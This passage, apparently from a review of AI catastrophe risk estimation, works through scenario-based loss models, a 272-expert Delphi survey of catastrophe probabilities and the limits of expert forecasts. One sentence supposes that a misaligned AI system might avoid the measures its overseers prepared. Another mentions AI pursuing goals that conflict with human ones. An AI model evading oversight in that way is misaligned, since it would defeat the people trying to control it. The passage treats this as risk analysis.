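Carpenter and colleagues compare their estimate with that of an analyst who relies on past losses and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. For each kind of event k, let λ_k be its yearly rate and μ_k its average loss. Their estimate of the expected yearly loss is

$$\sum_{\text{observed}} \hat\lambda_k \hat\mu_k + \sum_{\text{imagined}} \hat\lambda_k \hat\mu_k$$

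The other analyst's estimate is lower by 1 − π times the second sum.

Suppose 20 ordinary losses a year average $5 million each, for a total of $100 million. Underwriters also consider an attack that has a 1% chance each year and would cost $10 billion, and another that has a 0.1% chance and would cost $100 billion. Each adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss, so the full estimate is $300 million. An analyst who accounts for only a quarter of the $200 million in expected losses from attacks would estimate $150 million.

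The difference in variability is much larger. If the ordinary losses are exponentially distributed, their yearly total has a standard deviation of about $32 million. Including the two imagined attacks raises this to about $3.3 billion, although almost 99% of years have neither attack. Carpenter and colleagues also show that the advantage of writing scenarios shrinks if the other analyst gradually learns to imagine disasters without a formal process.

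These results follow almost directly from the definitions, since leaving out part of a sum of positive numbers makes the total smaller. The theorems measure error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk, and assume that the underwriters' errors in the size of losses average out to zero. Without that assumption, scenarios can make the estimate worse. If an attack's true contribution is $100 million a year, leaving it out causes an error of $100 million. An estimate of $150 million would be off by only $50 million, but an estimate of $1 billion would be off by $900 million. An overestimate is better than leaving the attack out only if it is less than twice the true value.

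The proofs also don't cover heavy-tailed losses, because they require a finite expected value of $e^{sZ}$. The result for the average still holds if the mean is finite, and the result for the variance holds if the variance is finite. Neither would hold if AI losses were as heavy-tailed as cyber losses seem to be.

A forecaster who wants the chance of crossing a threshold can avoid this problem by adding the imagined events to the crossing hazard:

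$$h(t) = \lambda P(Z > L - X(t)) + \sum_{\text{imagined}} \hat\lambda_k P(Z_k > L - X(t))$$

This formula doesn't need a finite mean. If the remaining gap is $5 billion, either of the two attacks alone would cross it, so together they add 1.1% a year to the hazard. The ordinary losses in the example add practically nothing, so nearly all of the hazard depends on the underwriters' judgement. If their rates are ten times too high, the forecast will be about ten times too high as well.

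Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They treat catastrophes as independent, although attackers may strike repeatedly once they discover a weakness. Scenario writers may choose events that resemble past ones or make dramatic stories. Malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions its overseers had prepared for. Adding scenarios doesn't show how much risk comes from events nobody has thought of, and a long list may make its writers overconfident that little is missing.

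### A panel of 272 experts

The largest attempt to quantify different AI catastrophes is the study by Saeri and colleagues, which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds, and 79% of the experts completed them all. Each expert rated only the risks in which they had expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Nine of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, and many more worked at universities.

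MIT FutureTech asked experts, for each of 24 risks, "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years. They divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion or an equivalent harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the most severe one.

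The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm under two scenarios for the five risks with the highest average severity. In the first scenario, governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the second, they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

| Risk | No new safeguards (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
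| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of at least 10%. With pragmatic measures, five, including environmental harm and unemployment, remained above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

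The findings reached a wider audience in July 2026 through Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, which described a one-in-five chance of mass harm that "could kill millions". The study's definition is much broader, because a $100 billion loss counts even if nobody dies. The study ranked the five risks in the table by average severity, but Axios presented them as the most probable. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which is not among the five, had a probability of about 17%, higher than two that are.

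It is also unclear whether the $100 billion has to come from a single event. Saeri and colleagues first set the limit at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. If AI-enabled crime cost $20 billion a year, it would reach $100 billion in five years by steady accumulation. One expert might count that as a catastrophe, while another might consider only sudden disasters. The answers may therefore mix the chance that cumulative harm X(t) crosses L with the chance that a single loss exceeds L.

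The intervals in the table show how precisely the study measured the average, and individual answers varied far more. If all 120 experts who listed dangerous capabilities as a speciality rated that risk, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points in their answers. For example, three-quarters of them could have answered 6% and the rest 68%, which would put the average at 21.5%, well above what most of them answered. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

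The experts' comments suggest that they disagreed about how AI works as well as about the numbers. On misaligned AI, some wrote that AI has no goals of its own, while others expected models to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by themselves by 2030. Seeing each other's answers could correct misunderstandings but couldn't settle this kind of disagreement.

Nobody asked the experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from the separate probabilities alone. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Under the experts' estimates, it could be as low as 21.5% if all the risks led to the same disaster. The categories overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could come under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

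Gradual harms fit the severity scale poorly. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, excessive reliance on AI came eighth out of 24, but it ranked 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest a risk may worry experts in ways the scale doesn't capture, or people may notice different risks outside their own field. They also think security disasters may be easier to picture at the catastrophic level than slow social change, which fits Li and colleagues' argument about trajectory neglect.

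### How well experts estimate small probabilities

Saeri and colleagues chose experts for their knowledge of AI risks, not for a record of accurate predictions. They cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people who have predicted ordinary events unusually well. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than other experts do. But superforecasters have no record of predicting catastrophes either, so their lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate.

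Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the panel's figures. However, they generally used a much stricter definition, which in one case required 800 million deaths instead of one million. If the number of deaths has a Pareto tail with index α, the chance of more than 800 million deaths is 800^(−α) times the chance of more than one million. Starting from the panel's 21.5%, a tail index of about 0.6 gives 0.35%, and one of about 1.15 gives 0.01%. The different definitions could therefore explain the whole gap. However, this calculation assumes that every catastrophe in the panel's estimate involves more than a million deaths, and many experts may have been thinking of financial losses.

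The absence of a catastrophe by 2030 would not show which expert was right. An expert who said 6% gave that outcome a probability of 94%, and one who said 1% gave it 99%, so it would hardly favour one over the other. It would be stronger evidence against an expert who said 68%, but even that expert allowed a 32% chance of no catastrophe.

Testing forecasts of rare events takes many forecasts. Suppose an expert gives each of many independent events a 1% chance, and 2% of them happen. A test would need around 900 forecasts to detect this error about four times out of five. No one can make 900 independent forecasts of AI catastrophes, and the experts on the panel disagree with each other by much more than a factor of two.

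Experts could be tested on smaller events that happen more often, such as whether an AI failure will cost a company more than $10 million in the next three months. This would show which experts regularly overestimate or underestimate the risk. Those who did well would deserve more trust about how often ordinary losses occur, but they might still be wrong about catastrophes, which can have causes that never produce a small loss.
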